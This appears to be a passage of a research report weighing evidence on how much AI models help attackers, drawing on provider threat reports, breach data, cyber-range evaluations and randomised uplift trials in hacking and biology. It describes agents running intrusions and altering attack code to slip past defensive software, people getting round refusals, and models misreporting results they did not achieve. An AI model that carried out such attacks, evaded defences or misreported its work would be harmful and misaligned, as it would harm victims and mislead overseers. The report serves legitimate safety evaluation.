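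Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the other components. Leaving skill out barely changed the ranking of the accounts, and the top six stayed in the same order. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. However, Claude graded skill from people's prompts and use of tools, and a model may have difficulty distinguishing a person's ability from its own.

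The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the choice of techniques changed slightly, with 8.9% more cases of looking up accounts inside a victim's network and 8.6% fewer of phishing. These shifts are small compared with the rise in risk ratings, so something else probably raised the ratings too.

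### How much could better detection explain?

Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed to the rise, but say they also saw more people asking for help with work inside victims' networks. That increase could also have come from Anthropic getting better at noticing such requests.

A short calculation shows how much detection would have to change. Let $s$ be the share of riskier accounts in the study, $\pi$ their true share among all malicious accounts, and $d_R$ and $d_O$ the chances that a riskier account and any other account end up in the study. Then

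$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d_R}{d_O}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that an account in the study is one of the riskier ones. These odds rose from $0.335/0.665$, or about 0.50, to $0.561/0.439$, or about 1.28. If the true mix of attackers did not change, the riskier accounts' chance of being caught, relative to that of the others, must have risen by a factor of about 2.5.

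For example, suppose there were 335 riskier accounts and 665 others in each period, and Anthropic at first caught 20% of each group. It would have caught 67 riskier accounts and 133 others, making the riskier share 33.5%, as in the study. For that share to reach 56.1% without any change among the attackers, Anthropic would have to catch about 51% of the riskier accounts while still catching 20% of the others. Catching twice as many of both would not change the share.

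A 2.5-fold change is large for half a year, but not implausible. Detection could explain part of the rise. Anthropic probably looked harder for AI-run intrusions after it found GTG-1002 at about the midpoint of the study. An agent that runs commands also leaves a fuller record than a chat, and the researchers kept only accounts with enough detail. If riskier accounts became 1.5 times as likely to be caught relative to the others, their true share would still have risen from 33.5% to about 46%.

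This calculation assumes that Anthropic would have given the same account the same score in both periods, which may not be true. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which used an earlier version of the same data, lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind Anthropic's ratings. If so, an account could get a higher score only because Anthropic's classifiers flagged more of its activity. The same request might also score higher when sent to a stronger model, since the score includes how much the model could help.

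Small changes like these could matter a lot. If the scores in both periods followed a bell curve with the same spread, raising everyone's score by about 0.6 standard deviations would be enough to move the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. With a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), that is about 6 points out of 100. A move from chatbots to agents probably explains little of the increase. Agents earn more points under the formula, but Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in scores among people who used only chat, only the programming interface or only coding agents.

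The rise was also mostly from low to medium risk. Verizon reported that less than 1% of the 793 accounts in its version, at most seven, were high or critical risk. The share of accounts rated medium or higher therefore gives almost no information about whether operations like GTG-1002's became more common.

### Two verdicts on the same accounts

Verizon's analysts and Anthropic's researchers drew different conclusions from largely the same accounts. Guru and colleagues wrote that AI seemed to be helping attackers conduct "increasingly sophisticated cyber operations with greater ease". Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "operational", because attackers were using it to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect.

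Verizon's analysts reached this view by checking how rare the techniques were. For each technique that an attacker had used AI for, they counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median was 55. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

This is good evidence that attackers mostly used AI for familiar methods. It can't show whether they also invented new ones, because Anthropic had sorted everything into MITRE's existing categories before Verizon's analysts began counting. The analysts acknowledge this and note that the more novel cases linked several stages of an attack. Neither team misread the accounts. Verizon's analysts asked whether the methods were unusual, as OpenAI had in 2024, while Anthropic asked how dangerous the people using them had become.

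### What breach investigators saw

AI providers find attackers by looking at their own customers, so records of break-ins are a useful check on the providers' findings. Verizon collected data on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and incident responders. If AI had greatly helped attackers, one would expect a change in how they got in.

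Phishing is the clearest test of whether attackers changed. It accounted for 44% of the methods of getting into a network that people in Anthropic's data had sought AI help with. Yet 16% of breaches began with phishing, the same share as a year earlier, and that share had barely changed for several years. Verizon's analysts suggest that AI may help inexperienced groups write better English without making their emails succeed more often against organisations. They could not measure fraud against individuals, where AI may have helped more.

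Exploiting software flaws did become more common. It accounted for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). In *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon told journalists that AI was cutting the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. That is a strong claim, given that most of the drop came before general-purpose hacking agents existed.

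Two other facts make AI a doubtful explanation for the rise in exploitation. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions. Attackers in the cases Mandiant handles therefore already favoured exploits before AI could have made much difference. Organisations also became slower to fix flaws, so attackers could have exploited more of them in 2025 without any new tools. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%, while the typical organisation had 50% more of them to fix.

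Mandiant also found that the median intruder stayed in a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11. If most intruders had begun to finish within hours, as some did in Anthropic's cases, the median would probably have fallen. But a small group of very fast attackers may barely change the median, and spies and North Korean workers, who stayed for a median of 122 days, push it up.

Most of these figures are shares, so they would look the same if AI had doubled every kind of attack. The data also overlap only partly with the months in which Anthropic saw riskier accounts, because Verizon's incidents end on 31 October 2025 and Mandiant's investigations are from 2025. They are decent evidence that AI had not transformed ordinary break-ins by late 2025, but they can't show whether that changed in 2026.

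### How fast the models improved

Tests of AI models can measure hacking ability without relying on investigators to catch attackers. The AI Security Institute has its staff estimate how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

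The estimates are rough because human experts had completed only about a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. The institute also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the model could do with a higher limit. Still, the trend is evidence that what attackers could get from AI really changed. At 4.7 months per doubling, the tasks AI could complete would have become about 2.4 times as long between the midpoints of the two halves of Anthropic's account study.

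The tests also show that models could do little reliably when GTG-1002 was active. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about two weeks after it detected the campaign, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The operators split the attacks into small jobs, which was a sensible way to use a model that was reliable only on short tasks. This suggests that the software around the model mattered as much as the model.

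Progress was faster still in late 2026. The AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

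Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump between the same two generations, with the average success rate on complete attack scenarios rising from 27% to 59%. Neither model succeeded at all on the hardest category of real-world targets.

The institute got the Zero Energy result with the model's safeguards switched off, so a criminal would not get it from the public version. Thesis9 also pointed out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error had given the model a head start. The result can't explain the published misuse cases either, because they came before it. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, but its weaker models had also improved since 2024, so better models are still part of the explanation.

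### Choosing what to publish

Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report partly for their novelty and warned that they were not typical. AI ran or coordinated most of them, but that is weak evidence about ordinary misuse. The account study covers an overlapping period, and only 6.5% of the people in it used Claude to move through a victim's network.

Examining more accounts also makes investigators more likely to find something extraordinary. Suppose that one malicious account in 500 belongs to someone running an orchestrated attack, and that this rate never changes. Investigators who examine 12 malicious accounts chosen at random have about a 2% chance of finding such a case, while those who examine 832 have about an 81% chance. If a company publishes its most striking case each time, its reports will tend to become more alarming as its investigations grow.

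Investigators don't choose accounts at random. In 2024, OpenAI mostly followed up tips about known groups, which could have uncovered something like GTG-1002's framework but probably not a lone hacktivist. Where investigators looked may therefore explain the spread of AI-run attacks to small actors, which Anthropic emphasised in 2026, better than it explains the appearance of the first such attacks.

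### Which explanations fit best

Agent products best explain the change in what AI did for attackers. With them, attackers no longer had to copy a chatbot's answers by hand, and four-fifths of the people in Anthropic's account study used Claude Code. Better detection can help investigators find an attack like GTG-1002's, but it doesn't explain how such an attack became possible. Stronger models were probably necessary too, because an agent that makes a mistake at every other step is little use to an intruder.

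The changed meaning of "uplift" explains much of the difference in the companies' wording, but not the difference in how attackers worked. Verizon's analysis suggests that most of Anthropic's 2026 cases would still be rated close to "incremental" under the question OpenAI asked in 2024.

Investigators' methods have the most influence on how common AI-run attacks appear to be. The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is probably partly real and partly the result of better detection and scoring, and no published figure separates the two. The 2025 breach data show little sign of a general transformation. A few attackers may well have changed a lot while most changed very little.

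Providers may also see a smaller share of attacks in future. The AI Security Institute found that the best open model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. An attacker who runs an open model on their own server doesn't appear in any provider's logs. Threat reports could therefore describe fewer AI-run attacks even as their number rises.

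## What have controlled uplift studies found?

Threat reports lack a comparison without AI, which researchers can provide by running a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model and compare the results. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally skilled and motivated, so the group without AI, called the control group, shows roughly what the other group would have done unaided.

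An uplift study's result is an average for the kind of people who took part, using particular models for a fixed time. It is also uncertain, since one group may happen to contain more talented people. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. If a difference isn't significant, either AI had no effect or the trial was too small to detect the effect.

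AI companies have run few of these trials. In *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with running one.

### Written plans and questions

In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation, each published a trial testing whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and internet access, and the other half had only internet access. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the gap for students was 0.25 points. Neither gap was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the uplift was at most mild.

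RAND gave the task to 15 small teams. The teams with a chatbot did not do significantly better, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least as large as RAND's would still appear about 64% of the time. RAND's teams also had to deal with refusals, whereas OpenAI's participants used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards.

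In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model helped people hack, using 62 of its own employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. They attempted one challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with Llama 3 as well, and Meta found no significant gain. Everyone used the model second, so practice could have made it look more useful than it was, which makes the lack of a gain a little more convincing.

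By May 2025 the results had changed. To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards for the trial. Every participant still made critical errors.

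The scoring also capped the measurable gain at fourfold, because the control group scored 25% and perfect plans would have scored 100%. This cap is below the fivefold gain that Anthropic's own analysis linked to significant additional risk.

Anthropic has since tested people with PhDs in biology. In its trial for Claude Opus 4.5, those using the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as people with only the internet. In the 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists using the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

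Novices gained even more in Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The researchers gave 57 people with little or no biology experience questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, a factor of about 3.5. The abstract reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the change in accuracy.

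The novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets the experts attempted, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many tasks the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices sometimes rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

For a long virology task in the same study, the researchers gave all participants the paper describing the underlying method. The group without AI scored 0.58 and the group with AI 0.53, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage on the other tasks came partly from finding the right literature, although they also accidentally left out part of this task's instructions.

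The design was weaker than a full randomised trial because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The study is still good evidence that models from 2025 helped novices answer hard questions on a computer. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute also found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory procedure as those with only the internet.

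### In the laboratory

A good written procedure is little use to someone who can't carry it out. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran with eight people in 2024. It found no uplift, but the tasks were basic and even the people without AI did well. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten novices also found no significant difference.

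*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, a trial run by the non-profit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for parts of the work of making a virus. All had internet access, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

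Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The confidence interval is very wide, consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. In that group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

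The trial had too few successes to settle the question. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 60 superforecasters and biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their forecasts were also too optimistic, at 12% without AI and 27% with it.

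One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill learned by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But the models also gave bad advice. On one task, 56 of the 60 people with AI who ordered materials seemed to have chosen correctly, yet only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 went on to use the right materials and method.

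Among people who could have succeeded, the success rate was therefore 41% rather than 21%, so hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The reanalysis, by staff at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, but the size of the increase would depend on how many people then failed at the hands-on stage.

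### Hacking

The trial that most resembles the misuse in the threat reports is described in Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. RAND ran it for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave hacking challenges to 157 people, from novices to technical users, and let half of them use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

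Most of the differences were not significant, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical users. AI helped novices most at the beginning, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on.

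Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical users 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was significant. Comparing only the people who finished can understate the gain in speed. If AI helps some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times raise the AI group's average time.

These participants used chatbots. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running newer models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process got stuck.

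This test of an AI agent had no control group, but the earlier trial provides a rough baseline. In that trial, almost everyone failed the harder challenges in up to eight hours, both with no AI and with a 2025 chatbot. A novice who can install Claude Code could apparently now solve them. Both the model and the product had changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

NeuroGrid, a large hacking contest, offers some evidence about skilled people. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported that teams with AI produced up to 1.4 times as much overall, and elite teams up to 4.1 times as much.

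Help Net Security reported that AI's advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams, but IT Brief reported that AI held less-skilled teams back. The organisers didn't randomly assign teams to use AI, so teams that brought AI agents may have been better prepared from the start.

### Feeling faster

Trials of ordinary programmers show why researchers should measure speed instead of asking people about it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for.

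The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), which is the slowdown that Hughes and colleagues cite. Checking and correcting a model's work can take a lot of time without feeling like effort. An attacker who says AI has doubled their speed could be making the same mistake, and so could an investigator who accepts the claim.

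The result was specific to experts working on familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand, so any such gains are missing from the data.

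Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. In a METR survey published in May 2026, participants reported that AI had made them about three times as fast (the median answer) and had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. True speed-ups for 2026 may well be large, but these answers can't establish how large.

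### What the trials could have detected

Most of these trials measured whether people succeeded or how good their answers were. Few recorded how much one person could produce, so most could not detect gains in output.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Could it show a skilled person producing ten times as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Biology experts and students | Mainly the quality of written answers | No |
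| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | People outside Anthropic | Quality of one written plan | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Accuracy | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Success, progress and time | No |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical users | Success, and time for those who succeeded | Only if one challenge became ten times faster |
| Becker and colleagues | Experienced developers | Time per task | Yes for one task at a time, but not for many agents working at once |
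| NeuroGrid contest | Novice to elite teams | Challenges solved in 72 hours | Perhaps, but organisers did not assign teams at random |

Suppose a professional intruder completes a challenge 90% of the time without AI and 95% of the time with it. A trial that records only success shows a gain of 5 percentage points, even if AI also cuts the time needed from a working day to 45 minutes and lets the intruder attack ten targets in a day. A test of novices doesn't have this problem, because someone who almost always fails has plenty of room to improve.

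These trials could therefore detect a large new ability in novices, as Zhang and colleagues did on computer-based questions. They provide much less evidence about skilled people, for whom speed and volume probably matter most. Measuring speed and volume would require trials with many targets and agents that run unattended.

Even among novices, a trial's average result can miss rare successes. Suppose AI lets one novice in 200 carry out a serious attack that they couldn't have managed alone. A trial with 78 novices using AI has about a two-in-three chance of including no such person. If 10,000 novices tried the attack with AI outside the laboratory, about 50 would succeed, and AI companies might publish the most striking cases.

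### Trials and real misuse

The trials partly match what investigators have seen. Hughes and colleagues found that forum beginners got little technical help from AI until the end of 2025, and the novices in RAND's trial mostly failed in the same period. The firewall attacker whose notes Amazon found could follow a model's plan but gave up when conditions changed, much as participants in the trial got stuck on the harder challenges.

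The clearest conflict between trial results and observed misuse comes from the autumn of 2025, when participants in RAND's trial struggled with their challenges only weeks after GTG-1002's operators had used Claude to break into several organisations. Both groups used models of a similar age, so better models don't explain the difference. GTG-1002's operators had skills, money, custom software and an agent that ran its own commands, while RAND's participants had a chatbot and eight hours.

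Most of the attackers in Anthropic's account study used Claude Code, so the chatbot trial is a poor guide to what they could do. The later test with an agent is closer to their situation, and its result fits the threat reports much better.

Trial participants and real attackers also differ in motivation and time. Zhang and colleagues paid an hourly rate to most of the people who answered their written questions, with no reward for good answers. The French hacktivist GTG-50029 chose the cause and the targets, and kept going for a month. Most trial participants have never wanted to break into anything, whereas people appear in threat reports because they tried, and often because they succeeded. Trials may therefore underestimate what a determined novice can do, while threat reports include little about the novices who failed.

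Studies can overstate or understate how much AI helps criminals, depending on how they handle safeguards. Hong et al. and Anthropic switched safeguards off, so their participants had more help than an ordinary customer would get. In RAND's hacking trial, half of the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. Criminals may put more effort than these participants into getting round refusals, or switch to another model.

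Trials can also make attacks look easier than they are. Sperisen and colleagues point out that the machines in their challenges have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find or build. A member of that trial's team wrote in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

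In biology, most controlled trials have tested novices, while Anthropic's published misuse cases involve working scientists. Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists are a closer match to those cases, but graders scored written plans, so the trials would have missed any time that AI saved.

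## How could uplift studies measure scale and automation?

A trial that gives each person one target can make a useful tool seem to reduce performance. Suppose a professional intruder working by hand spends eight hours on each target and gets into half of them, which is one success per 16 hours of work. With agents, the same person starts 20 attacks, spends ten minutes on each and gets into three. The success rate has fallen from 50% to 15%, so researchers who measured only that rate would conclude that AI made the intruder worse. But the intruder now succeeds once per 67 minutes of work, about 14 times the earlier rate.

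Trials with many targets and unattended agents could detect this gain, but only if researchers counted the hours that the participants themselves worked.

### What to measure

Time to completion is the simplest outcome to add, but researchers have to decide how to treat people who never finish. RAND left them out of the speed comparison in its hacking trial. Suppose five people without AI try a challenge with an eight-hour limit, and two of them finish, after two and three hours. Of five people with AI, four finish, after two, three, six and seven hours. Among those who finished, the average is 2.5 hours without AI and 4.5 hours with it, so AI appears to slow people down. If each unfinished attempt counts as eight hours, the averages become 5.8 hours without AI and 5.2 with it, so the group with AI is slightly faster.

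Even that probably understates the gain, because the people who ran out of time might have needed 20 hours. Researchers can handle this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They can then count an unfinished attack as taking longer than the time limit, without guessing how much longer.

Researchers calculate successes per operator-hour by dividing successful attacks by the hours a person worked, excluding time when agents ran alone. Those hours have to include the time spent checking the agents' reports. When the AI Security Institute tested one of its own computing environments, a model found a multi-step attack for under £150 in fees. Another method, having models analyse source code, was easy to set up but took more human time than any other, because experienced engineers had to pick out the important reports.

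Cost per success has to include the cost of failed attempts. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides enough detail to estimate it. The researchers had ten professional security testers and several AI agents look for flaws in a university's live network. The professionals found an average of 6.9 valid flaws each, which comes to about $87 per flaw for ten hours of work at the paper's rate of $60 an hour. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, cost about $30 per valid flaw in its cheaper version and $66 in its better one.

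These costs exclude the researcher who watched the agents throughout and the work of rejecting false reports. Five of the cheaper version's 11 reports were wrong. A low cost per success may also mean that the targets were easy. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), AI took over user accounts in a simulated company network for an average of $17.47 each, but taking over an account gives an attacker much less than taking over a whole network.

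The number of operations that one person can run in parallel depends on how much attention each needs. If an agent needs six minutes of help an hour, a person can supervise at most ten, and probably fewer because several may need help at once. Researchers could give participants one, five or 20 targets and see where successes per hour stop rising. They should count targets rather than agents, since many agents may be working on the same target. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at a time, all on the university's network. Running them in parallel still helped it cover the network, because it could investigate a promising machine immediately while continuing its search, whereas one of the professionals noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

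Researchers running a trial can also record every time a person steps in, which AI companies can only infer from their logs. They should note how long each intervention took and what the person had to know. RAND's researchers dealt with a stuck process for Claude Code, which takes no knowledge of hacking. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed, it found each one with at least one level of hint. A few words from an expert can therefore matter a lot, even though a count would record them as just one intervention.

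The last outcome is the hardest target a participant reached, which shows whether AI helps people attack better-defended organisations or only more of the weak ones. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of its easy real-world challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so researchers need to check that their difficulty levels are in the right order, ideally by timing skilled people on the challenges.

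### Whom to compare

A full study would have seven groups. Six would be novices or skilled people working without AI, with a chatbot, or with agents, and the seventh would be agents working alone.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Novices with a chatbot and novices without AI | Whether advice lets beginners do something new |
| Novices with agents and novices with a chatbot | What automation adds to advice |
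| Skilled people with agents and skilled people without AI | How much more a capable attacker gets done |
| Novices with agents and skilled people without AI | Whether AI brings beginners up to a professional's level |
| Skilled people with agents and novices with agents | How much expertise still matters |
| People with agents and agents alone | Whether the person helps or gets in the way |

The person using a model may well lower its performance, since Zhang and colleagues found that novices with a model often did worse than the model alone.

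The groups without AI should have search engines, free attack tools and perhaps a small budget for buying a kit, or the study will overestimate uplift.

Researchers also have to record what people did with AI, because participants may not use it as intended. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of an in-person hacking contest, many teams planned to cooperate with an AI assistant but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. Contestants with more AI expertise wrote better prompts. A study that trained some novices to use agents could show how much of the skilled group's advantage comes from hacking knowledge and how much from skill with AI.

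How large a gain looks depends on whether researchers report it as a ratio or a difference. Suppose AI raises novices from one success a week to four, and skilled people from ten to 30. Novices improve fourfold and skilled people threefold, but each skilled person adds 20 successes a week and each novice adds three. A study should report both the ratio and the difference.

### How many people a trial needs

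A trial that counts successes needs very large groups when most people fail. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% with it. Researchers usually design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With those conventions, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0475 + 0.09}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

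where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two success rates and 7.85 comes from the two conventions.

Now suppose that everyone finishes and AI halves the time they take. Completion times are usually lopsided, with a few people taking very long, so researchers analyse their logarithms. Halving the time lowers the logarithm by 0.69. If the standard deviation of log time is 0.8, about two-thirds of people take between 0.45 and 2.2 times the typical time, and each group needs

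$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{2 \times 0.8^2}{0.69^2} \approx 21$$

people. A trial with 25 people in each group would therefore probably detect a halving of time but would be almost useless for telling 5% from 10%.

Measuring speed has less of an advantage when few people finish. A trial needs about 65 finishers across both groups to detect a doubling in the rate at which people finish. If only one person in five finishes, researchers have to recruit about 330 people. Measuring speed therefore works best with skilled people or easier targets.

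*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on the chance of a false alarm for new claims. That would raise the two group sizes in the example to about 730 and 36.

### The closest tests so far

Since 2025, several organisations have tested agents on attacks against whole networks. The AI Security Institute built two simulated company networks, The Last Ones and Zero Energy. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced an open collection of simulated networks with defensive software on some machines.

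| Test | Network | Main result | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | A live university network with about 8,000 machines | The best agent system outscored nine of ten professionals | IT staff who knew about the test and let it continue |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Simulated, about 20 machines | The best model averaged 22 of 32 steps and finished three of ten runs | None |
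| *AgentCyberRange*, 2026 | Several simulated networks | Agents completed some realistic attacks but were unreliable from start to finish | Defensive software |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Simulated, with strong security | The best model finished all 12 runs | Defensive software, but nobody to respond |

Counting the steps a model completes in a simulated attack lets researchers compare models that rarely finish. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute estimated that one simulation, The Last Ones, would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, while the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. But the steps are not equally hard, and a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later ones. Mythos Preview failed another simulation, which included industrial equipment, because it got stuck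 in the ordinary computer network, so the result doesn't show whether it could attack the equipment.

Results from the Zero Energy cyber range show why researchers should also record time and cost. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, so it matched GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). But its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A pass-or-fail score would not have shown that the newer model was nearly three times as fast.

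The number of runs also matters, particularly because *AgentCyberRange* found that results varied a lot between runs. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Repeating a run is fairly cheap. A hundred runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $17,000, while Lin and colleagues paid each of their professionals $2,000.

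Researchers also need to check success independently, because models sometimes report results they didn't achieve. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* scored models from network traffic and security logs instead of the models' own accounts. It also tested them with and without stolen credentials, which would help separate the ability to get into a network from the ability to move through it.

### Defenders and money

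None of these tests included a security team trying to stop the attacker. This matters especially for measuring scale, because someone running 50 agents will probably set off more alarms than one careful person. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* could alter their attack code to get past defensive software, but they left warning signs when they did.

Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but note that these are much more expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Researchers could reduce the second problem by using the same defenders for every group and not telling them when attacks will come. A cheaper option is to end any run that sets off a fixed number of serious alerts. This would penalise careless attacks, but it couldn't show how a real team would respond.

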